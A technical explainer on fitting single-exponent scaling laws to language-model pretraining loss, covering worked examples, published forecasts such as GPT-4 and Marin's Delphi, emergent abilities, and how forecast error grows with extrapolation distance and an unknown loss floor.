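# Single-exponent scaling laws: when they extrapolate well and when they mislead about capability thresholds

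## Scaling laws and the two kinds of forecast made from them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs and use it to estimate how a much larger run will perform. The simplest version has a single exponent, so the same rate of improvement holds over the whole range of scale. For large language models, such formulas closely track the average prediction error over many orders of magnitude, but they are far less useful for predicting when a model will first add three-digit numbers correctly.

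### Loss, parameters, data and compute

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, an algorithm adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The pretraining loss is the average penalty, measured in nats, over held-out text, which the developers kept out of training. A model that always divided its probability equally among 15 tokens, including the true one, would have a loss of about 2.71 nats; with 7 tokens, the loss would be about 1.95.

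Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and data (D) is the number of tokens it processes in training. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains that running a model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

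### The single-exponent law

In terms of compute the law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss. E is the floor, or irreducible loss. Most sentences could continue in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor would pay some penalty, and no amount of compute removes it. What remains above the floor, L − E, is the excess loss, and only this part follows a power law. A sets its size at a given compute (the value of A depends on the units of C). The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks.

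Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, excess loss therefore falls along a straight line, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−α), wherever on the line one starts. The straightness depends on subtracting the right floor. Nobody observes E directly; the fit has to estimate it together with A and α.

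The slope of a real scaling curve changes over its range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe three stretches as training data grows: an early plateau where the model does little better than a best guess, a middle interval of power-law decline, and a final approach to the floor. A single exponent describes the middle interval for the family of models that the researchers measured. Broken power laws join several slopes to try to cover more of the range.

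### A worked example

For example, with a floor of 1.7, an excess loss of 1.0 at 10^21 FLOP, and an exponent of 0.15, the law is L = 1.7 + (C / 10^21)^(−0.15).

| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.00 | 2.70 | – |
| 10^22 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 0.29 |
| 10^23 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.21 |
| 10^24 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| 10^25 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.10 |

With α = 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining excess loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 100 times.

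These numbers are close to a real fit, with one exception. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

They interpret E as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. The parameter term is the extra loss that a model of finite size would have even if it were trained perfectly, and the data term is the extra loss from training it for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Their fit gave E = 1.69, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28.

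To express this as a law in compute alone, one splits each compute budget between parameters and data to minimize loss. The best N then grows as C^(α_D/(α_N+α_D)) and the best D as C^(α_N/(α_N+α_D)). With these substituted back, both terms shrink as C^(−α_N·α_D/(α_N+α_D)), which is C^(−0.15) with the fitted values. The example departs from the fit only in its starting excess loss, which is set to 1.0 to simplify the arithmetic. The fit implies about 0.64 at 10^21 FLOP.

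Older work reports a much smaller exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a compute law with no floor and found that the total loss falls roughly as C^(−0.050). Much of the gap between 0.05 and 0.15 arises because the smaller exponent describes the total loss, while the larger one describes only the part above the floor. In the worked example, the total loss falls with an apparent exponent of 0.056 near 10^21 FLOP, and that exponent falls to 0.019 by 10^25. Extrapolating a power law with no floor from the first two rows of the table gives a loss of 1.71 at 10^25 FLOP, whereas the curve gives 1.95. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to level off, since natural language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no sign of this in the range they could measure.

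### Where the law came from

Researchers were trying to predict a model's performance before fully training it long before large language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) proposed a method for predicting how well a classifier would suit a task without training every poor candidate on the full training set. Cortes and colleagues, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wanted to devote scarce computing resources to the most promising candidates. Developers fit scaling laws today for much the same reason.

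*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) extended the idea to modern neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. According to *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), most earlier work on learning curves had shown exponents with a magnitude of 0.5 or 1, whereas the new ones lay between 0.07 and 0.35. If error has no irreducible floor, halving it takes four times the data with an exponent of 0.5 and about 20,000 times the data with an exponent of 0.07.

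Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, modelled how error depends on data and model size together. Kaplan and colleagues then added compute, using language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier use of one learning-rate schedule for all models, which understated what could be achieved with less data. The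 constants in a scaling law depend on how the models are trained as well as on the kind of model.

Researchers still haven't settled why loss should follow a power law. A review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), found that studies of deep networks seldom ran statistical tests or tried rival formulas, and it considered the power law only a good candidate. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still listed the reason for the power law in language-model loss as an open question. Zhao and Ren do derive exponents from assumptions about how smooth the target function is and how rare its useful features are, but the assumptions are idealised (one derivation supposes that a model learns a feature perfectly the first time it appears). For now, trust in an extrapolation has to rest mostly on how accurate earlier ones have been.

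### Coarse forecasts and onset forecasts

A coarse forecast predicts the average loss, or the aggregate score over many tasks, of a model trained with 10 to 10,000 times more compute than the largest run in the fit. That ratio is the extrapolation distance. To predict loss, the forecaster puts the larger C into the formula. Predicting an aggregate score requires another fitted curve, but averaging over many tasks tends to smooth out jumps on individual tasks.

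These distances correspond to periods that matter for planning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. At that pace, compute grows by a factor of ten in about 17 months and by a factor of 10,000 in a little under six years.

A coarse forecast is also easy to check. The forecaster leaves one or more of the larger runs out of the fit, predicts their loss, and compares the predictions with the actual results. Zhao and Ren recommend this check, along with repeating runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The repeated runs show how much of the prediction error is due to chance.

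An onset forecast answers a more particular question: at what scale will a named ability cross a named level, say 80% of three-digit additions correct? Here the unknown is C, so the forecaster has to run the formula backwards:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

Inverting the scaling law to estimate compute from loss magnifies small errors. Suppose experience with other models suggests that the ability appears when loss reaches 2.05, give or take 0.05. In the worked example, a loss of 2.10 corresponds to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 2.00 to 3.1 × 10^24. An uncertainty of 0.05 nats either way would be respectable for a coarse forecast, but it becomes a factor of nearly seven in compute, or more than a year at fivefold annual growth. The exponent 1/α, here 6.7, magnifies any proportional error in excess loss, and the magnification is greater when the curve is flatter.

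Predicting the task score from the loss is harder. The example assumed that a known loss goes with a known score, but the scaling law doesn't relate the two. Loss is an average over all the held-out text, and addition problems make up a tiny share of it, so two models could have the same loss and differ a good deal at arithmetic. The forecaster needs a second curve, from loss to task score, and has to fit it on models that may all still be failing the task.

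Kaplan and colleagues warned at the outset that smooth gains in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do. They compared the loss curve to the growth of an economy, which is smooth in the aggregate but doesn't show which technologies will produce it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, two philosophers, make a related distinction between a weak and a strong scaling hypothesis. The weak hypothesis, that test loss falls as a power law in compute, is falsifiable because a curve that flattened early would refute it. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that it is not falsifiable, since it specifies neither the abilities nor the scale at which to expect them. They also call the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, which seems too harsh given their account of how engineers use it to choose model sizes. Their objection to the strong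 hypothesis suggests that a usable onset forecast has to specify an ability, a level and a scale in advance.

### Emergent abilities and the dispute over predicting them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. "Emergent" has become the usual term for such abilities. On a plot of task score against scale, the score stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. The paper therefore concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating smaller models' scores.

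One of their examples is a set of problems that involve adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP, roughly five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data, for instance, could lower it.

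Flat scores can also wrongly suggest that more scale won't help. Even the largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, without the architectural change they had proposed.

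Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this definition of emergence far too broad, since by the same standard every human ability that takes years to develop, including language, would count as emergent. They prefer a narrower test that requires a jump to be both sharp and hard to predict. Other researchers hold that much of the sharpness comes from the choice of metric. That dispute is about scoring and does not affect the loss curve.

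Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, even while overall performance improves steadily. They say that researchers cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will change this, and that experts disagree about how unpredictable the leaps really are. Their example is again arithmetic, where models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. That jump followed a change in how people used the models, which a curve plotted against training compute does not capture.

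## When one exponent predicts pretraining loss well

Developers have used single-exponent laws to predict the final pretraining loss of large language models before training ended, and their published predictions were very close. In each case, they used the same training recipe for the large model as for the small models to which they fitted the law. A recipe includes choices such as the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the batch size, and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Formulas of the same kind have also led to poor recommendations, most famously about how large a model to train, when they were fitted to small models trained with unsuitable settings.

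### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known forecast is of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a single-exponent law in compute with a floor. OpenAI fitted it to smaller models trained with the same methods, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI measured loss on text from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data.

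OpenAI says its prediction of GPT-4's final loss was highly accurate. It published a plot in which GPT-4 falls on the fitted line, but gave no error figure. It also withheld the model's size, data and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the range of the plot at about ten orders of magnitude in compute. If that is right, the fitted runs spanned about six of them and the prediction extrapolated over the other four.

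OpenAI's reason for making the forecast affects how far the result generalizes. A developer cannot afford to try many settings on a run as large as GPT-4, so OpenAI had built training methods that would behave predictably across scales, and it used the loss forecast to check that they did. The success therefore reflects the engineering as well as the formula. (The company also forecast GPT-4's results on some coding problems, with a shorter extrapolation.)

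Marin, a project that releases its models with their recipes and data, ran a more open test in 2026. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models that starts at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and a preregistered loss forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOP. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on about 630 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, at an extrapolation distance of 300. In the worked example above, where the loss at 10^23 FLOP is 2.20, a 0.2% error would be about 0.004 nats, or less than 1% of the excess loss.

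Delphi's recipe maps each compute budget to a full model configuration and uses a formula to adjust the learning rate as the number of training tokens grows. Marin trained held-out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with several seeds.

Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a second forecast by the same team, for a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. The team registered a loss of 2.252 before launch. According to a summary published with the post, the run achieved a lower loss, which is a better result than predicted but still an error in the forecast.

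These are only a handful of cases, and developers might not publish a forecast that missed badly. Marin registered the forecasts for its two runs in advance, so this selection doesn't affect them, but it could have affected which forecasts other developers published.

Some evidence also suggests that a power law is the right shape for the curve. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) and compared power-law fits with exponential ones. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for fits of loss against training data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for fits of loss against model size. An exponential is a fairly weak alternative, so a more flexible curve might fit better still.

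### How small the fitted models can be

Forecasting would take much less compute if researchers could reliably fit scaling laws to very small models. Many had concluded that they couldn't, and a survey by Margaret Li and colleagues found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is poor tuning.

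The researchers fitted their law to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to guide decisions during the research, and reserved models of 268 million for the final test. They increased training data in proportion to parameters, so the test models took about 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. They trained all the models on the same collection of educational web text.

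Lourie and colleagues trained models with random configurations of seven hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training. They included the batch size, the weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) and the learning rate, which ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. The team trained more than 800 configurations at each of the four sizes used to fit the law, 128 at each validation size and 64 at the test size. The law describes only the best loss at each combination of parameter count and data, because a badly configured model can have almost any higher loss.

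To see how much searching the law needs, they repeated the fit with fewer configurations per scale:

| Configurations per scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy for a reliable estimate |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

A researcher who stopped at 16 might reasonably have decided that models this small don't follow a scaling law at all.

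Other choices made the law more precise but were not needed for it to appear. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of parameters and data, instead of following one best run per size, halved the mean squared error on the test models. Lourie and colleagues also trained each model at a constant learning rate after a short warmup, then branched off extra runs in which the rate fell almost to zero over the last fifth of training. Fitting these decayed runs cut the test error by 98%. A high learning rate keeps the parameters moving near a good solution, and lowering it lets them settle, so the decayed runs give a cleaner measure of what each model can do.

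With full tuning and decay, the mean squared error at 268 million parameters was 0.00002, or a typical miss of about 0.0045 bits per character. (Bits per character measure loss per character rather than per token, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.) This is impressive given that the smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU. But the test model is only about a hundredth the size of Marin's largest Delphi model, and all the runs used the same seeds and data and closely related architectures.

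Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random draws would include at least one of these configurations 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. The smaller model needs about 16 draws to reach 73%.

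Lourie and colleagues attribute the difference to the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which counts the independent directions in which changing the settings moves the loss near its best value. It falls as models grow and reaches one in their larger models, even though the nominal number stays at seven. Ignoring noise between seeds, the gap between the best loss found by random search and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of configurations tried. Sixteen times as many trials would shrink the gap by a factor of 4 if γ were 4, and by a factor of 256 if γ were 1.

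Uneven tuning biases the fitted curve as well as adding scatter. If a researcher gives every size the same short hyperparameter search, the small models end up further from their best loss than the large ones do. The left end of the curve is then too high, so the fitted slope is too steep and the forecast for a larger model is too optimistic. Tuning the small models more thoroughly takes fairly little compute, since one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 at 4 million.

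### The disagreement over model size

The best-known failure of small-scale fitting concerned how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.73, where C is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows roughly as C^0.5. For a thousandfold rise in compute, Kaplan's exponent implies 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much data, and Hoffmann's implies about 32 times as much of each. Lourie and colleagues note that developers undertrained early large models as a result, citing GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM.

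A loss forecast can be fairly accurate even when the exponent for model size is wrong. Under the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model 4.9 times too large for its budget, trained on 4.9 times too little data, has an excess loss only about 12% above the best attainable. Loss changes slowly near the optimum, so the data used to find the optimum constrain it weakly. Even so, with an exponent of 0.15, removing that 12% by adding compute would take about twice the budget.

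Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed part of the gap to the learning-rate schedule. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced it to other causes: how researchers count parameters, how long they warm up the learning rate, and whether they tune hyperparameters separately at each scale. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that such choices affect small models most.

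The parameter count is the easiest cause to show with numbers. A language model has an embedding table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and usually an output table of the same size that turns the model's final state into a score for each token. These tables grow with the vocabulary and the width of the network, but not with its depth, so they make up most of the parameters in small models. The output table accounts for about 3.2 million of the 3.5 million counted parameters in the smallest model that Lourie and colleagues trained, but 52 million of 270 million in their largest.

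Kaplan and colleagues left output tables out of their parameter count. This greatly lowers the count for small models but hardly changes it for large ones, so model size appears to grow faster as compute rises. From the smallest to the largest model in the same series, the count grows 78-fold with the output table and about 950-fold without it. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced the disagreement, using two-layer transformers, by including or excluding the embedding parameters.

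A fixed-length warmup probably biases the estimate in the same direction. The model learns slowly during warmup because the learning rate starts near zero. At a small compute budget, larger models train for fewer steps, so warmup takes up a larger share of their training and makes them look worse than they should. This effect fades at large budgets, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Delphi's recipe avoids this by making warmup 10% of the run.

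Lourie and colleagues found that the method of counting model size made little difference to their own scaling laws, since six counts each gave a reasonable fit. This is consistent with the account above because they were asking how well the law predicts loss. A law can predict loss well under several definitions of model size and still give a different best size under each.

Hoffmann's exponent is also open to question. One method in that paper fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute and takes the lowest point as the best model size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, report that the parabola biases the estimate even on synthetic data with no noise. Developers who use this method may still be choosing sizes that are somewhat off, though their loss forecasts may not be much less accurate as a result.

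### Conditions for adequacy

A fitted exponent holds only for the mixture of text that produced it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A training set of D tokens has sampling noise of about D^(−1/2), which hides any weaker correlation, so the model can use context only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), where γ here depends on the text and not on hyperparameters. Substituting the longest usable distance for n gives an excess loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

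Researchers can estimate both quantities before fitting a scaling law, and the predicted exponents matched those of models trained from scratch. The exponent γ was 0.325 for a set of machine-written short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The theory covers only cases where data, not model size, limits the loss, and Cagnetta and colleagues tested it on small models.

By contrast, when Barkeshli and colleagues trained on progressively simpler imitations of natural text, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The two papers' results conflict on which exponent depends on the text, but in either case a developer who changes the mixture between the small runs and the large one may be extrapolating the wrong slope. A developer who added a large share of code, for example, would need new small runs. Even changing the tokenizer shifts the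 loss per token, without making the model any better or worse.

The standard law also assumes that almost every training token is new to the model. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, D stands for both the amount of text available and the amount processed, but these differ when a developer trains on the same text several times. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula then cannot describe overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse on new text. With data held fixed, the formula predicts that loss will keep falling as parameters are added, but in practice it can start to rise.

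Their replacement separates D, now the number of distinct training examples, from T, the total number processed with repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The terms in h account for a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. The exponents are also fitted constants. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the predicted loss cannot exceed it. When h is small and no data repeats, the overfitting term matters little and the formula behaves like the standard one.

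Bryant and Liu also measured how well the standard formula extrapolates. They refitted it to nine sets of runs, each time leaving out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute. One set comes from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which used about 1,000 models to develop Farseer, a more elaborate law in which model size and data interact. The table gives the standard formula's typical error on the left-out runs for the sets of language models. Errors are in log loss, so an error of 0.02 means the predicted loss is off by about 2%.

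| Runs | Typical error in log loss |
|---|---|
| Farseer models | 0.022 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' models | 0.023 |
| Small models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal | 0.037 |
| Models trained on repeated data | 0.093 |
| Models trained with a learning-rate schedule like Kaplan's | 0.098 |
| Transformers trained on repeated short stories | 0.167 |

The simple formula does well on the Farseer models, even though their developers proposed a more complicated law for them. Repeated data makes its error at least four times as large. The runs with a Kaplan-style schedule did not repeat data, so an unsuitable training recipe may worsen the fit as much as a shortage of text does. Bryant and Liu report that their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, and that the next-best formula's error was usually about 1.5 times as large. Independent tests would be useful, because they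 designed both the formula and the comparison, and their formula has eight fitted constants while the simple one has five.

Loss can still follow a power law when training data is repeated. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues held the data fixed and found that adding passes over it or adding parameters led to overfitting under existing recipes. They then retuned the regularization, the techniques that discourage memorization. The best weight decay was 30 times larger than standard practice, and with it the loss again fell as a power law in parameter count. A forecaster could use that law for further runs on the same fixed data, but it has its own constants and floor.

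A pretraining law covers one stage of a model's development. After pretraining GPT-4, OpenAI trained it further with human feedback, and the loss forecast did not extend to that stage. Many developers add midtraining, a stage between the two that uses a more selective mixture of text. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* treats midtraining as a separate forecasting problem, using math text as the test case. One of its methods fits a new curve for every combination of compute, data mix and learning rate, and predicts the end of each run from its early part. There is no reason to expect the pretraining exponent or floor to hold in a new stage.

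Extrapolation distance is the hardest condition to quantify. With a careful recipe, Marin extrapolated successfully across a 300-fold increase in compute. GPT-4's success across a 10,000-fold increase suggests that longer extrapolations are possible, but it is weak evidence without an error figure. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), however, refitted the standard formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and found less encouraging results. The formula described the full set well, but when fitted only to the lower-compute runs, it predicted the higher-compute runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

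*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that its law "transfers cleanly" over a factor of ten in model size. The typical error in log loss was 0.079 on the held-out models and 0.048 on the models in the fit. The held-out error, about 8% of the loss, seems too large to call the transfer clean. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in compute from 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by only 7%, so a forecast with an 8% error could not reliably distinguish the two compute levels.

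The distance of extrapolation matters even more when a developer uses scaling laws to choose between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Placing them before each block of computation worked better at every scale where the laws were reliable. Beyond the tested sizes, the other placement appeared to overtake eventually if each design was fitted with its own loss floor, but not if both shared one. Estimates of the floor from small models vary too much between samples to show which fit is right, so Lourie and colleagues preferred the design that was ahead near the tested sizes.

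## How forecast error grows with extrapolation distance

A small error in the slope of a scaling law changes the forecast little near the fitted runs and much more far beyond them. How fast the forecast error grows depends on the number of runs, their spread in scale, their scatter, and whether the forecaster must also estimate the floor. If the floor is known, the fit is an ordinary linear regression and the error has an exact formula.

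### Error bars for a straight line

Suppose a forecaster has K runs at scales x_1 to x_K, measured in compute, parameters or data. Let u_j = log₁₀ x_j, so that an increase of one in u_j is a tenfold increase in scale, and let y_j be the natural logarithm of the excess loss. If the power law holds, the points (u_j, y_j) lie along a straight line, apart from scatter with standard deviation σ due to seeds and imperfect tuning. If σ is 0.01, runs typically miss the line by about 1% of their excess loss.

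The least-squares line always passes through the average point (ū, ȳ), so its prediction at a target scale u* is

ŷ(u*) = ȳ + b·(u* − ū)

where b is the estimated slope. The average height ȳ has variance σ²/K. The slope has variance σ²/S_uu, where S_uu is the sum of the squared deviations (u_j − ū)², and the distance from ū to the target multiplies any error in it. The errors in height and slope are uncorrelated, so their variances add, which gives the standard error of the forecast:

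SE = σ·√(1/K + (u* − ū)²/S_uu)

Distance in this formula is measured from the middle of the fitted scales, not from the largest run. Far from the data, the second term dominates, so the error grows in proportion to the number of factors of ten between that middle and the forecast scale.

Take four runs at tenfold spacing and a target three factors of ten beyond the largest. The target is then 4.5 steps from the mean, S_uu is 5, and the standard error is σ·√(0.25 + 4.05), or about 2.1σ. If each run is only twice the size of the one before, S_uu shrinks to 0.45 and the standard error for a target at the same distance is 5.2σ. The wider series is also cheaper. It costs 1.11 times as much compute as its largest run, and the series of doublings costs 1.88 times as much. (Small models need more tuning, which uses up some of the saving.)

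The forecaster has to estimate σ from how far the runs fall from the line. Four runs and two fitted constants leave two degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends ±4.3 standard errors, instead of the ±1.96 that would apply if σ were known. With ten runs the multiplier would be 2.3. For four runs, the interval is ±8.9σ for the tenfold series and ±22σ for the doublings. In the worked example, if the largest run used 10^22 FLOP and the estimated scatter is 1%, the tenfold series predicts the excess loss of 0.25 at 10^25 FLOP to within about 0.02 nats, and the doublings predict it to within 0.05 or 0.06.

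The same method also works for curves. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) measures how sensitive the forecast is to each fitted constant, combines those sensitivities with the estimated covariance of the constants, and applies the same kind of multiplier. Each extra constant in the formula removes one degree of freedom.

### Which runs matter most

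The forecast can also be written as a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S_uu

Lourie and colleagues call h_j the leverage of run j. An error of ε in y_j moves the forecast by h_j·ε. For the tenfold series and a target three factors of ten beyond the largest run, the leverages from the smallest run to the largest are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If the largest run's excess loss is 1% too high, the forecast is 1.6% too high. If the smallest run's is 1% too high, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast is 1.1% too low. If the runs are spaced by doublings instead, the smallest and largest runs have leverages of −3.2 and 3.7.

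Because the weights always add up to one, an error that inflates every run's excess loss by the same proportion inflates the forecast excess loss by that proportion too. Errors that differ between small and large runs, such as those from uneven tuning, grow with extrapolation distance.

Lourie and colleagues use these weights to plan experiments. They estimate how fast more tuning reduces the error at each scale, multiply that error by the scale's leverage, and find the split of a fixed compute budget that minimizes the total. Their example has four evenly spaced scales and a target one step beyond the last, where the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The second scale would get almost no runs because its weight is 0. They have not yet tried the plan in practice, and following it literally seems risky, because a line fits any two scales perfectly and the middle runs are needed to check whether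 the trend is straight.

In the regression formula, adding a run never increases the standard error. But the formula assumes that every run lies on the same line, and a run that doesn't can pull the forecast away from the true value. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest training lengths at each model size for this reason, and the fit improved noticeably on their validation models. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) reports that fitting a subset of runs chosen for the target can predict it better than fitting all of them. A preference for compute-heavy runs did not explain the gain.

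### The unknown floor

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the floor. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the fit, and error in that estimate usually affects the forecast more than scatter in the slope does.

Over a modest range of scale, changing the floor has almost the same effect on a scaling curve as changing the slope. In the worked example, the true law has a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15. Suppose a forecaster measures loss perfectly at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP but wrongly sets the floor at 1.75. The best-fitting line has an exponent of 0.157 and misses the four runs by only about 0.3% of their excess loss, an error small enough that ordinary differences between seeds could hide it. At 10^25 FLOP, the true law predicts a loss of 1.951, while the fitted law predicts 1.973.

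Treating the floor as a third unknown in the regression increases the standard error of the forecast. The table gives this error as a multiple of σ for the worked example with four runs, the largest at 10^22 FLOP. The figures with an unknown floor are first-order approximations.

| Factors of ten beyond the largest run | Tenfold spacing, known floor | Tenfold spacing, unknown floor | Doublings, known floor | Doublings, unknown floor |
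|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 17 | 5.2 | 100 |

Not knowing the floor barely affects the error at the largest run. At 1,000 times that scale, it multiplies the error by eight if the runs are spaced tenfold apart and by about 20 if each run is double the size of the previous one. With 1% scatter, the standard error in the doubling case is as large as the excess loss. Four runs are also too few to estimate σ here, because fitting three constants leaves one degree of freedom, and the 95% interval then extends nearly 13 standard errors either way.

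A wider range of runs greatly reduces the forecast error. Seven runs at tenfold spacing cover six factors of ten, roughly the range OpenAI may have used to predict GPT-4's loss. At four factors of ten beyond the largest run, the standard error is about 12σ with seven runs and 30σ with four. If the scatter were 1%, an error of 12σ would be 12% of the excess loss. A very close forecast at that distance therefore requires low scatter as well as a wide range, or some luck.

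Lourie and colleagues show this effect with real models by repeatedly fitting the law to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of their four smallest model sizes. The fitted curves agreed well near the data and spread apart far from it. A long enough extrapolation depends only on the estimated floor, and those estimates varied widely.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared two designs for models that handle images and text, with six points per design over about a factor of ten in compute. It reports that the floor traded off strongly with the exponent. However, moving the designs' shared floor by up to 10% either way left the gap between their exponents almost unchanged, at 0.077 to 0.078. The difference between two exponents can therefore be more stable than either exponent alone, at least when both designs have the same floor.

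Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size, so omitting it doesn't solve the problem.

*Skaling* (2026) fits the difference in loss between pairs of runs in which one run had at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. Taking the difference cancels the floor, so the slopes can be fitted first and the floor estimated afterwards. For the standard two-resource formula, this cut the error on distant targets from 2.46% to 0.79% on the Farseer runs, and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another set. Subtraction adds no data, so the improvement must come from weighting the same runs differently. The smaller gain on the second set suggests that the floor accounted for only part of the error there.

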